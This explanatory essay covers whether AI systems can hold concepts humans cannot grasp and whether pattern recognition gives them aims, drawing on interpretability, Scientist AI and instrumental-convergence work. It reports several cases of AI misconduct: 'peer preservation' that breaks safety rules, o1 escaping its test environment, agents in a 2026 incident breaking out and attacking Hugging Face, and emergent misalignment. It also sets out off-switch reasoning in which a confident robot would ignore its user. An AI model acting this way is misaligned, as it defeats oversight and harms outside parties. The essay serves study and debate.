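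The mathematics is sound, but it supports much less than it seems to. For one thing, the last paragraph described *P* in a few lines by using a richer language, one that can refer to the first language's list. Each language leaves some subset undescribed, but this doesn't show that there is a subset no language can describe.

The same argument applies to a mercury thermometer. If the height of the column can vary continuously, there are uncountably many sets of heights, and most have no description, but nobody concludes from this that thermometers contain alien meanings. Pierucci and colleagues accept the general point, writing that most subsets of *Z* are arbitrary cuts or noise and don't count as representations.

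Real networks are also finite. A layer with 4,096 activations, each stored in 16 bits, has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. If we call that number *N*, there are 2ᴺ subsets, and in principle someone could describe any of them by listing its members. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the gap becomes one of complexity, since most such lists would be far too long to write. But a network's weights compute every distinction it really uses, so the weights and the program that runs them already describe each one exactly. For a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits, that description takes 140 gigabytes, about as much text as 200,000 novels. This is extremely long, but it is already stored on a disk. The network can't draw any distinction that would need a longer description than that.

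The remaining problem is that the weights specify how the network draws a distinction, but not what the distinction is about. Pierucci and colleagues note that researchers can designate a state, for instance by its coordinates, long before they can interpret it. Counting can't settle whether every state that matters has a short and meaningful interpretation, so they leave that question to experiment. All their examples are hypothetical. One, the "echoid", would make distant words in a text more likely to share a letter, which is odd but easy to state. Another would lie halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. That halfway point exists in the geometry, but nobody knows whether anything in a model depends on it.

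Pierucci and colleagues' best argument starts from the fact that researchers who look inside models keep finding familiar concepts such as refusal, sentiment and truth. They compare the lack of unfamiliar concepts to the physicist Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why we see no aliens, and suggest that the search method explains it. Most methods start with a concept that people have already named and look for something in the model that matches it. Even when a method doesn't start with a named concept, researchers tend to judge it by whether they can label the results. The familiar findings are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that models use only human concepts, although models trained mostly on human writing should share many of them anyway.

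Their definition also leaves open whether humans lack a concept for a xeno-representation only for now or could never form one. They hope for partial translation and, where possible, eventual understanding, so some of their cases could turn out to be unexplained rather than untranslatable. McGinn makes the stronger claim that there are some concepts humans could never form.

### Could a concept be beyond translation?

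Donald Davidson thought the whole idea was confused. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he tied having concepts to having a language in which one can say true things. Suppose a stranger makes noises that nobody can translate. To judge that the noises are true sentences, or sentences at all, you would have to match some of them with sentences of your own. If none match, you have no evidence that the stranger is speaking. Davidson accepted that translation can fail locally, but he held that people can recognise such failures only when a large number of other sentences do translate.

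Nagel replied that a philosopher among the permanent nine-year-olds could repeat Davidson's argument and conclude that nothing lies beyond their concepts. The philosopher would be wrong, because general relativity does. Nagel's reply seems right about what exists, but it is less effective against the narrower point that nobody could have good evidence of a wholly untranslatable language.

Davidson's argument applies only partly to machines, because a network's internal state isn't an utterance. Even if researchers can't put a state into words, they can find that it recurs in certain circumstances and that altering it alters the output, which would be evidence that it has a function. The argument does cast doubt on whether such evidence justifies calling the state a concept. The state might just be a useful mixture of cues, and stable effects alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

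The physicist David Deutsch went further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he called people "universal explainers". Any general-purpose computer, including a person with pencil and paper, can run any program that another can, given enough memory and time. So a person could in principle follow any program a machine can run. The machine's only advantages are speed and memory, and people can build tools to add to their own. Deutsch thinks that claiming there are things we could never understand amounts to claiming that the world is inexplicable, which he puts on a par with believing in the supernatural.

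But following a program is different from understanding what it does. A clerk working through a 70-billion-weight model by hand, at one multiplication a second, would need more than 2,200 years to produce a single word, and might finish without knowing why the model produced it. Deutsch would answer that explanations are shorter than computations and that people can always create new ones. This is disputed, because a pattern made of ten thousand faint cues may have no explanation much shorter than itself. If so, the limits on human time and memory would matter a great deal.

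Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry have a more modest reply to McGinn. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), they distinguish having an intuitive feel for something from representing it correctly. Nobody can picture four-dimensional space-time, yet physicists can write down its equations, and engineers use them to correct the clocks on navigation satellites. They say McGinn's arguments show at most that people could never grasp some answers intuitively. In *The End of Science?* (2020), written with Taner Edis, they add that people extend their minds with tools such as writing, mathematics and instruments. People can keep combining these tools, so nobody can say in advance where human reach stops.

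This is the most convincing of the replies, but it has an awkward consequence for machines. If the only way to represent a pattern is to run the network that found it, people who have the network can represent the pattern. But a person who suspects that the network works against her interests has to rely on it to check whether she is right.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A few teams have tried to take an idea out of a machine and teach it to people. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess purely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that human players lack. They reported the work in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and in a journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

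In each position, the program searches possible continuations, chooses one and rejects others. Schut's team recorded the network's internal activations along the chosen continuation and a rejected one. They then looked for a simple direction in the space of activations along which the chosen continuation scored higher. To do this they used convex optimisation, a family of methods that reliably find the best solution to well-behaved problems. They treated each direction they found as a candidate concept.

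Many candidates were no use for teaching, so the team filtered them. To test each one, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly expressed it, then checked whether that version picked the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. To screen for novelty, they kept only candidates that fitted the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games.

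Four grandmasters then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each. They tried some unaided, studied others alongside AlphaZero's preferred play, then tried a new set. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. These percentages fit 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, which would mean 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying AlphaZero's play and 24 out of 52 after. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so part of the gain may come from getting used to the puzzles. The players failed to learn one of the concepts.

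The study shows that people can learn at least some ideas that a superhuman program found without human help. It doesn't show what share of the program's ideas people could learn, because the team picked concepts that were teachable. The players also learned from examples rather than a definition, so they may have picked up a similar idea of their own that leads to the same moves.

### From a network to stated rules

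Physicists have got further and found rules they can write down. A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with fine particles floating in it, as in Saturn's rings. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, Yu, Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Burton (2025) tracked such particles in three dimensions and trained a network on their movements. They gave the network separate parts for the force between two particles, the drag of the gas, and outside influences such as gravity. Each part stood for a quantity physicists already had a name for, so the team could plot what that part had learned and read off the rule.

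The network's forces accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data. A leading particle attracts the one trailing it, while the trailing particle repels the leader. Physicists had suspected such an asymmetry but had not measured it this precisely. Contrary to common assumptions, a particle's charge is not simply proportional to its radius, and the distance over which the force fades depends on the particle's size, which standard theory did not include. As a check, the team worked out the particles' masses in two independent ways, and the answers agreed.

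People had missed all of these patterns but could understand them at once, partly because the team had decided beforehand which kinds of quantity the network could express. Its results could surprise them about the forces but could hardly have included something that wasn't a force. This approach works well where people already have roughly the right concepts.

### What a language model can put into words

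With a language model, researchers can look for the parts of its activity that are ready to come out as words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this for Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer they measured how a small change in the activations *h* shifts the model's final state, at the same point in the text and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

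*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

Combining *J* with the table that turns final states into words gives one direction for every word in the model's vocabulary. Pushing the activations along the direction for "lightning" makes the model more likely to say "lightning", either now or later when the occasion arises. Gurnee's team use the term "J-space" for the states that can be built from a few of these directions, typically 25 at most. In one experiment, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied, the direction for "orange" was the strongest across a range of layers.

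The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but some tasks depend on it. When the team suppressed it heavily, the model's success on questions that need several silent steps of reasoning fell almost to zero, though the model could still judge grammar and classify the mood of a text. Anthropic says in a plain-language account of the work that the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does.

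The 90% is not a measure of alien thought. The team also split the activation patterns for ordinary named concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space. The outside part held about 93% of the variance, even though people have a word for every one of these concepts. Swapping the inside parts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside parts. Most of a concept's representation therefore does something other than enable the model to name the concept. Features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as tracking position in a line.

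Some content also moves in and out of the J-space depending on the task. When the model only had to continue a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in its J-space. When the team asked when the events took place, "past" appeared as the model read the same passage. People likewise usually follow the grammar of their first language without thinking about it until someone asks.

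But the method can't rule out xeno-representations either. It defines its directions only by vocabulary words that the model handles as a single unit, so it would miss a distinction that has no such word. Pierucci and colleagues mention a tool that might come closer to an answer, the natural language autoencoder. It turns a model's activations into a description in words and then tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Whatever it can't rebuild is missing from the description, but a poor tool would also leave out things that words can express.

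### Do different learners find the same patterns?

There is a more hopeful line of thought, on which the world itself pushes every capable learner towards the same concepts. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, called this the natural abstraction hypothesis, and set it out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A sealed jar of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but hardly anything outside the jar depends on more than the temperature, the pressure and a few other totals. If *X* is the detailed state of the gas and *Y* is whatever happens far away, there is a short summary *f*(*X*) that predicts *Y* about as well as the full details do:

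P(*Y* | *X*) ≈ P(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

Wentworth conjectured that most physical systems have such summaries, that everyday human concepts largely correspond to them, and that a wide variety of minds and machines would learn nearly the same ones. If so, machines should seldom need concepts that people can't acquire.

The faint image features that networks use to classify photographs are a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a tiny change to the picture destroys them and they would not survive at a distance. The hypothesis may be right about trees and temperature, but many useful patterns may still not be natural abstractions.

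*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) makes a related claim about existing models, that as networks become more capable, they converge on one shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or from text. The researchers gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. More capable language models agreed more with vision models, but the best score was only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers said they didn't know whether this was strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

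Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that chance can inflate scores like these. Some scores compare the whole layout of items in one model with that in another. With 1,024 items and thousands of activations for each, even two sets of random numbers get a positive score, and the score rises as the models get wider. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one model has 32 layers and the other has 24, there are 768 pairs to compare, and the best of 768 chance scores is usually higher than the best of 100. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so they would appear to converge even if they didn't.

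To correct for this, Gröger's team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recomputed the best-match score many times. Call the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed τ. The calibrated version of a raw score *s* is then

max[ (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ]

If τ is 0.4, the correction reduces a raw score of 0.5 to about 0.17. The team applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On the usual measure of whole-layout agreement, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance agreement on that measure is only 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are.

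Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are or on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, and note that weak evidence for global convergence does not refute it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tries to identify what models share by measuring relations and distances separately at both local and global scales. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) then showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the best match over layers can itself remove a global trend. It is therefore still an open question whether models converge globally.

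Even complete convergence would only show that different models learn the same concepts. Pierucci and colleagues note that two networks could learn the same distinction while people have no concept for it, and something like this has already happened. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of different designs pick up similar image features too faint for people to notice, which would explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another. For convergence to help, the shared concepts would also have to be ones that people hold or can learn. That is Wentworth's second conjecture, and comparing models with models doesn't test it.

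### When a model's abstractions pass ours

Understanding may also get harder as models improve. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger reported a conjecture by Olah, a pioneer of research into the insides of neural networks. Olah expected very simple models to be easy to interpret and somewhat stronger ones to be harder, because their concepts are muddled. Even stronger models would be easier again, as they learned clean concepts that people recognise. Beyond human ability, models would become harder to interpret as their abstractions grew increasingly alien.

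Vision models offer little support for the middle of that curve. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people examples and then had them predict which images would activate a given part of a network. None of the nine models tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

Chess offers some evidence about whether people can understand machines that surpass them, because ordinary programs already play at or above the level of the best people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, which drive its best play, accuracy fell to between 50%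 and 65%. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations.

A more mundane explanation is that deep layers have to turn an assessment of the board into a choice of move, and they may drop concepts they no longer need. Gurnee's team saw something similar in Claude, where the final layers switch from representing abstract content to representing the next word. Also, Lomasov and colleagues compared layers within a single model, whereas Olah's conjecture is about weaker and stronger models.

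So far, the readable part of language models has not shrunk as the models have grown. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to keep a concept in mind, it tended to show up in the J-space more often in the larger models. But the concepts were fruit and simple sums, which people understand as well as any model does, so the result is weak evidence about what happens past human ability. AlphaZero is a better guide. It plays far better than any human, and grandmasters could still learn some of its ideas. So if machines do become harder to understand at that level, they don't become impossible to understand all at once.

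## Does recognising patterns give a machine aims of its own?

A machine could recognise patterns that nobody can follow and still be harmless, if it only reports what it finds. Several prominent scientists expect machines to be like this, and think people who fear otherwise are attributing animal motives to software.

### The case that prediction is not desire

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, but that the goal comes from somewhere else: "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Some people crave power, he argued, because of how natural selection shaped our species. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun applied the same reasoning to survival. Animals that didn't try to stay alive left few descendants. AI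 systems never went through that selection, so they will have a survival instinct only if someone builds one in.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments from hundreds of podcast interviews. They found that LeCun's optimism also rests on countermeasures, such as a personal assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AIs as a spam filter would. He and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the present state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagreed about what would happen next and why.

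In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a passage reproduced in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to a person along with the likely results and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, ranks routes but isn't rewarded when a driver takes one, so nothing would lead it to trick him. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that such a program wants anything.

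The training rule for the late-parcel program supports his view. The program adjusts its weights by comparing its forecast with an outcome already on record. Making a parcel late could not improve the program's score, because the parcel arrived months ago. Training on fixed records therefore never directly rewards influence over the world, however clever the program becomes.

But Pinker and LeCun consider only evolution and design, which leaves out training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before reward, much as natural selection favours whatever traits came before offspring, and the designers don't write the result. Language models could also acquire drives by imitation, because they learn from text by people, who have evolved drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that copying these drives could explain "peer preservation", in which an AI system breaks safety rules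 to protect other AIs even though this doesn't help with its user's task.

### A machine that only states probabilities

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, takes both routes seriously and wants to build a predictor that avoids them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part proposes theories to explain the data. Another answers questions by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. A user supplies a question with its context (X) and a possible answer (Y), and the system returns the probability of Y given X. For example, an engineer might describe a bridge and ask how likely a cable is to fail within a year.

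Bengio and his co-authors argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances, or ways of acting on the world. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is supposed to keep only the intelligence. Its affordances are slight because the data and starting assumptions determine one correct probability for each question, leaving it nothing to choose. Goals, on their account, involve an arbitrary preference for one outcome over another. Ordinary training on probabilities contains no such preference, though it would if the designers counted errors about one outcome double. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan.

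To learn from human writing without copying human drives, the system treats "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements. If an author writes that AI will never surpass people, the system has observed only that he wrote it. It then weighs possible causes, including that the claim is true and that he wanted to reassure his readers. The system is supposed to explain people's motives without acquiring them.

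A theory might fit the data and still carry a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues answer that an agenda makes a theory longer, and each extra bit halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. This argument is weakened because any theory that explains human behaviour already has to describe agents, and an agenda that reuses that description might need only a few more bits.

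Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tried to prove more. They require training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They then group all possible predictors by error score and consider how many in each group are dangerous. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* the most that training can multiply that share. Then

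P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity. Bengio's team expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong safety judgements that all fit together, and *C* to be small because training contains no signal that points to the dangerous predictors. But the theorem assumes this second point, and an accidental correlation between low error and danger could make *C* large.

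The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents that contain the predictor, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language account from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system. Bengio and colleagues require the system to explain its reasoning in ordinary language, but they concede that representations it can't put into words might hold beliefs that it never reveals. So the design gives the least assurance about patterns that the system can't put into words, if there are any.

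So far Scientist AI is mostly a funded plan. LawZero started with $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. But the research LawZero lists consists only of papers and includes no trained Scientist AI. The 2026 safety case gives requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no algorithm for it.

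### How a predictor becomes an agent

If someone built a perfectly disinterested predictor, a few lines of code would be enough to turn it into an agent. The code would list some possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to bring about a chosen result, carry out the best one, add the outcome to the predictor's next input, and repeat. The combined system would pursue a goal even though the predictor had acquired no desires. Bengio and colleagues describe this method as a way a user could misuse their own system.

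The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep taking this step because agents are worth more. Drivers don't really want directions; they want to be at their destination. A person who has to approve each action also slows everything down. If human checking takes a fraction *h* of the time in some process, and the machine's share of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

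1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

When *h* is one half, the process can run at most twice as fast, even if the machine's part takes no time. A trading firm that keeps a person in the loop loses to one that doesn't.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to look at. A predictor of late parcels has only the records the company kept, whereas an agent could send test parcels down the routes where its predictions were least certain. An agent can also choose only to predict, so in principle it never has to do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is a mistake.

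A reasonable objection is that prediction alone can produce a very capable system, since language models got most of their knowledge from predicting fixed text and developers trained them to act afterwards. This supports Bengio's design, but it also suggests that the step from predictor to agent is short, since developers have taken it with nearly every leading language model.

Some writers think a tool would tend towards agency even if nobody added a loop. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with its owner's resources. The most powerful of those resources may be the tool itself, so the best plan could be to let it act. The tool could rank that plan first without any desire to be free. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying their book on AI risk, say that training AIs to be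 more effective tends to make them more driven. They cite OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Karnofsky's separation of calculating from acting therefore describes some software accurately, but it depends on people continuing to want it.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even without a loop, a predictor affects the world through the people who read its forecasts. Gwern points out that Karnofsky's example, a navigation app, has this problem because when many drivers follow the app, they change the traffic it is predicting.

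Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcomes it is about. Let D(θ) be the pattern of outcomes that follows when people use a model with weights θ. Ordinary training assumes that these outcomes stay the same whatever the model says. Perdomo's team call a model θ* performatively stable if it is the best possible fit to the outcomes that its own use produces:

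θ* = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ*)

Take a model that publishes the risk of a run on a bank. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the risk really is 5%. If it publishes 95%, they rush to withdraw their savings and the risk really is 95%. Both forecasts are accurate. A common way of scoring a forecast *p* is the squared difference from what happened, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. When the forecast is accurate, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), and the two forecasts do equally well:

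0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer the forecast that spares the depositors, and it can even favour the alarming one. If the alarming forecast were 99% and produced a 99% risk, its average penalty would fall to 0.0099, because a near-certain disaster is easier to predict than a small chance of trouble. A system that developers selected for the accuracy of its published forecasts could come to prefer the disaster without caring about banks.

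Repeated retraining can have a similar effect. Suppose publishing a 60% forecast of a run produces a 70% risk, and publishing 70% produces 80%. If the developers retrain the model after each round to match the observed risk, the forecast climbs to 95% and stays there, even though nobody wanted a run and the model had no aim of causing one.

Scientist AI's rules deal with part of this. Outcomes after publication can't affect the training run that produced the forecast, so training doesn't reward the system for causing them. Users can also ask how likely a bank run would be if nobody saw the forecast. That question has a definite answer, but publishing the answer changes the risk, so it may be the wrong number to publish. When there are several forecasts that would each come true if published, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate, auditable code that follows explicit rules. Someone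 has to write those rules, and a fund that had bet against the bank would write different ones from the bank's depositors.

### What an agent would pursue

For agents, the debate centres on two claims the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, an agent could be better than any person at finding patterns and use them all to make paperclips.

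The thesis holds only if "intelligence" means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and if no belief, however well supported, would force every intelligent agent to adopt a particular goal. It allows exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent. It is close to Pinker's distinction between being smart and wanting something. Pinker found this distinction reassuring because a clever machine need not want power, but Bostrom found it alarming because such a machine need not want what people want either.

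Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two different senses. A machine that could outdo people at everything would presumably be able to reflect on its goals, as people do, but the orthogonality thesis concerns only the narrower skill of finding means to a goal. This is fair criticism of arguments that treat the goal as beyond question. Still, a machine that examined its goals would have to judge them by some standard, which might be the values it already had.

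The larger weakness is that orthogonality is only a claim about which goals are possible, not which ones training actually produces. A model trained on human writing is unlikely to end up with a goal drawn at random from all conceivable ones.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their final goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

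We can make the claim more exact by counting outcomes. Suppose an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we assign its preferences over the ten outcomes at random, nine out of ten such agents, on average, would choose to stay on. Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

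The counting argument assumes that the agent cares about outcomes beyond its present task, plans far enough ahead, understands that people might switch it off, and can easily prevent this. LeCun denied that designers would have to build such an agent. In an online debate with Russell in 2019, he replied that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on. A limited goal removes much of the incentive to resist being switched off, although a robot with such a goal could still resist while the job was unfinished. Training also doesn't draw preferences at random, and it produces agents that are only roughly good at what it rewards, whereas the theorems are about perfect agents.

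In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that agents' preferences are random. He found that rational agents would then lean towards keeping their desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He found no general lean towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the result only weakly supports predictions of catastrophe.

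An incident in July 2026 suggests that training can produce something like these tendencies. During a cybersecurity evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI agents faced tasks that, because of an oversight, they couldn't solve legitimately. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, found that more than 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board and that hundreds of them broke out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally useful, often without a specific plan for how it would help them cheat.

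That is close to what Bostrom's argument predicts, and harder to reconcile with the idea that such drives appear only if someone builds them in. But the agents were trying to pass a test that people had set, so their behaviour looks more like reward hacking with some instrumental goals than like a lasting aim of their own. They also weren't simply trying to survive, since some gave up their own environments to relay data for the others.

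### From seeing more to being good

One old and hopeful argument is that wisdom would solve the problem. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody knowingly does wrong, and Kant thought reason itself binds us to the moral law. If they are right, a machine that sees patterns people miss might also see moral truths people miss, and would act on them.

Recognising patterns could give a machine moral aims of its own only if there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, the machine's way of learning leads it to them, and recognising them is enough to change what it does. Philosophers have long disagreed about the first condition. On the second, Bengio and colleagues say that Scientist AI has no guarantee of reaching moral truth, any more than human scientists do. Data show what people have called wrong, and a learner could predict those judgements perfectly without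 assessing whether they were right.

The third is the hardest to defend. David Hume held that reason alone can't move anyone to act, and that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger isn't contrary to reason. Defenders of Socrates can reply that anyone who prefers this hasn't fully understood what destruction would mean. That might be true of people, who usually flinch at suffering when they picture it clearly, but there is no obvious reason it should be true of a machine, whose understanding and motivation may have come from different training.

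If the argument were correct, a machine might act on moral reasons no person could follow and do something that looked monstrous. People would have trouble telling it apart from a machine that was simply wrong.

A weaker version of the claim is that a capable machine would at least know what people want. This is very likely true. Language models can already explain why a customer would be angry about a hidden fee. But a machine can use this knowledge for many purposes. Let *W*(*a*) be its estimate of how much a person would welcome an action *a*. A system could use *W* to serve the person by picking the action with the highest value, or to torment them by picking the one with the lowest. A shop that wants revenue would use *W* to work out how high it could push the fee before customers left. A better estimate would make the system more effective at any of these aims.

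Experiments show that a model can know what people want and still act against it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it turned malicious, as did the teacher model trained on insecure code in *Subliminal Learning*. Nothing in those examples taught GPT-4o that people enjoy being harmed. The training changed its behaviour but seems unlikely to have removed much of what it knew about human wishes.

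Knowing what people want does help if the machine's goal already refers to their wishes. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell considered a robot whose goal is to give its user what they want, but which isn't sure what that is. Suppose it estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Letting the user block the plan if it is bad is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

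That reason shrinks as the robot learns more. Suppose it is 99% sure of the plan, and the user wrongly blocks 5% of good plans. Acting at once is now worth 9.7 and deferring is worth about 9.4, so the robot would do better to ignore the user. If it is right about the user's wishes, this may be fine. But a machine that relies on patterns the user can't follow will often look to itself like a machine that knows better, and the user will have no way to check. (Whether a goal stated in human terms would keep its meaning as the machine's concepts changed is a further difficulty.)

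### Whose aims does an assistant have?

The arguments about agents in general leave open what aims present-day assistants are likely to have. In 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic proposed an answer called the persona selection model. They suggest that a language model first learns to imitate the many kinds of character in human writing, and that further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. As Pierucci and colleagues summarise the view, people can describe the Assistant's beliefs, goals and habits in roughly the terms they use for each other.

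This explains the insecure-code result rather well. We can treat each training example as evidence about which character is speaking. Suppose the model begins with odds of 99 to 1 that the character is well-meaning, and a malicious character is twice as likely to hand over insecure code without a warning. Ten such examples multiply the odds of malice by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the character is now about ten times as likely to be malicious as well-meaning. The numbers are invented, and real training doesn't calculate this explicitly, but the explanation predicts that an innocent reason for the insecure code would prevent the effect. Betley's team tested this by having users in the training examples say that they needed the code for a security class. The model trained on those examples did not become malicious.

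The rival view, called the "Shoggoth" view after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is that the underlying model has aims of its own and only plays the part of the Assistant. Marks and his co-authors, quoted by Pierucci and colleagues, say that such an agent's psychology could be "alien or inscrutable". They use this view, without endorsing it, to test whether the persona model leaves anything out.

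The argument for Scientist AI, though made for another purpose, is relevant to this dispute. Predicting fixed text gives a model no reward for what happens afterwards, so this training provides little reason for hidden aims to develop beneath the characters. Reinforcement learning does reward results, and it can strengthen behaviour that no character in the training text showed. The more developers use it, the less they can assume that a human-like persona explains everything the model does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could support either side, because loyalty to a group is a very human motive but a thousand copies cooperating on an improvised message board is an unfamiliar situation for humans.

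A tendency that persisted across unrelated characters would be a sign of deeper aims. If a model steered towards getting more computing power whether it was playing a nurse, a villain or a weather service, the choice of character wouldn't explain the behaviour. There is currently better evidence for the persona model, at least for assistants still trained mostly by imitation.

Human-like aims are easier to recognise than alien ones, but they aren't necessarily safe. The characters in human writing include flatterers, zealots and people who will do a great deal to avoid dying. An assistant could adopt a familiar human motive and pursue it using many faint cues that no person could combine.

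## Would a goal stated in human terms survive a change in the machine's concepts?

People state goals in terms of things they recognise, such as patients, pain and money. A machine that keeps learning may come to describe the world in other terms. Researchers use the word "ontology" for the things and properties in which a person or machine describes the world. When a machine's ontology changes, its goal has to be restated in the new one, and there may be several ways to do this, or none. The problem would remain even if training had given the machine exactly the goal its makers intended, because they stated that goal in the old terms.

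### Two readings of "healthy"

Suppose a hospital trains a machine to keep patients healthy, using thousands of past cases in which doctors scored how much each treatment improved the patient's health. Each case also records the change in the patient's symptoms (*S*), expected lifespan (*L*) and test results (*R*), on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). These three scores always moved together. For example, an antibiotic that cured pneumonia got +2 on all three, and the doctors gave it +2 for health.

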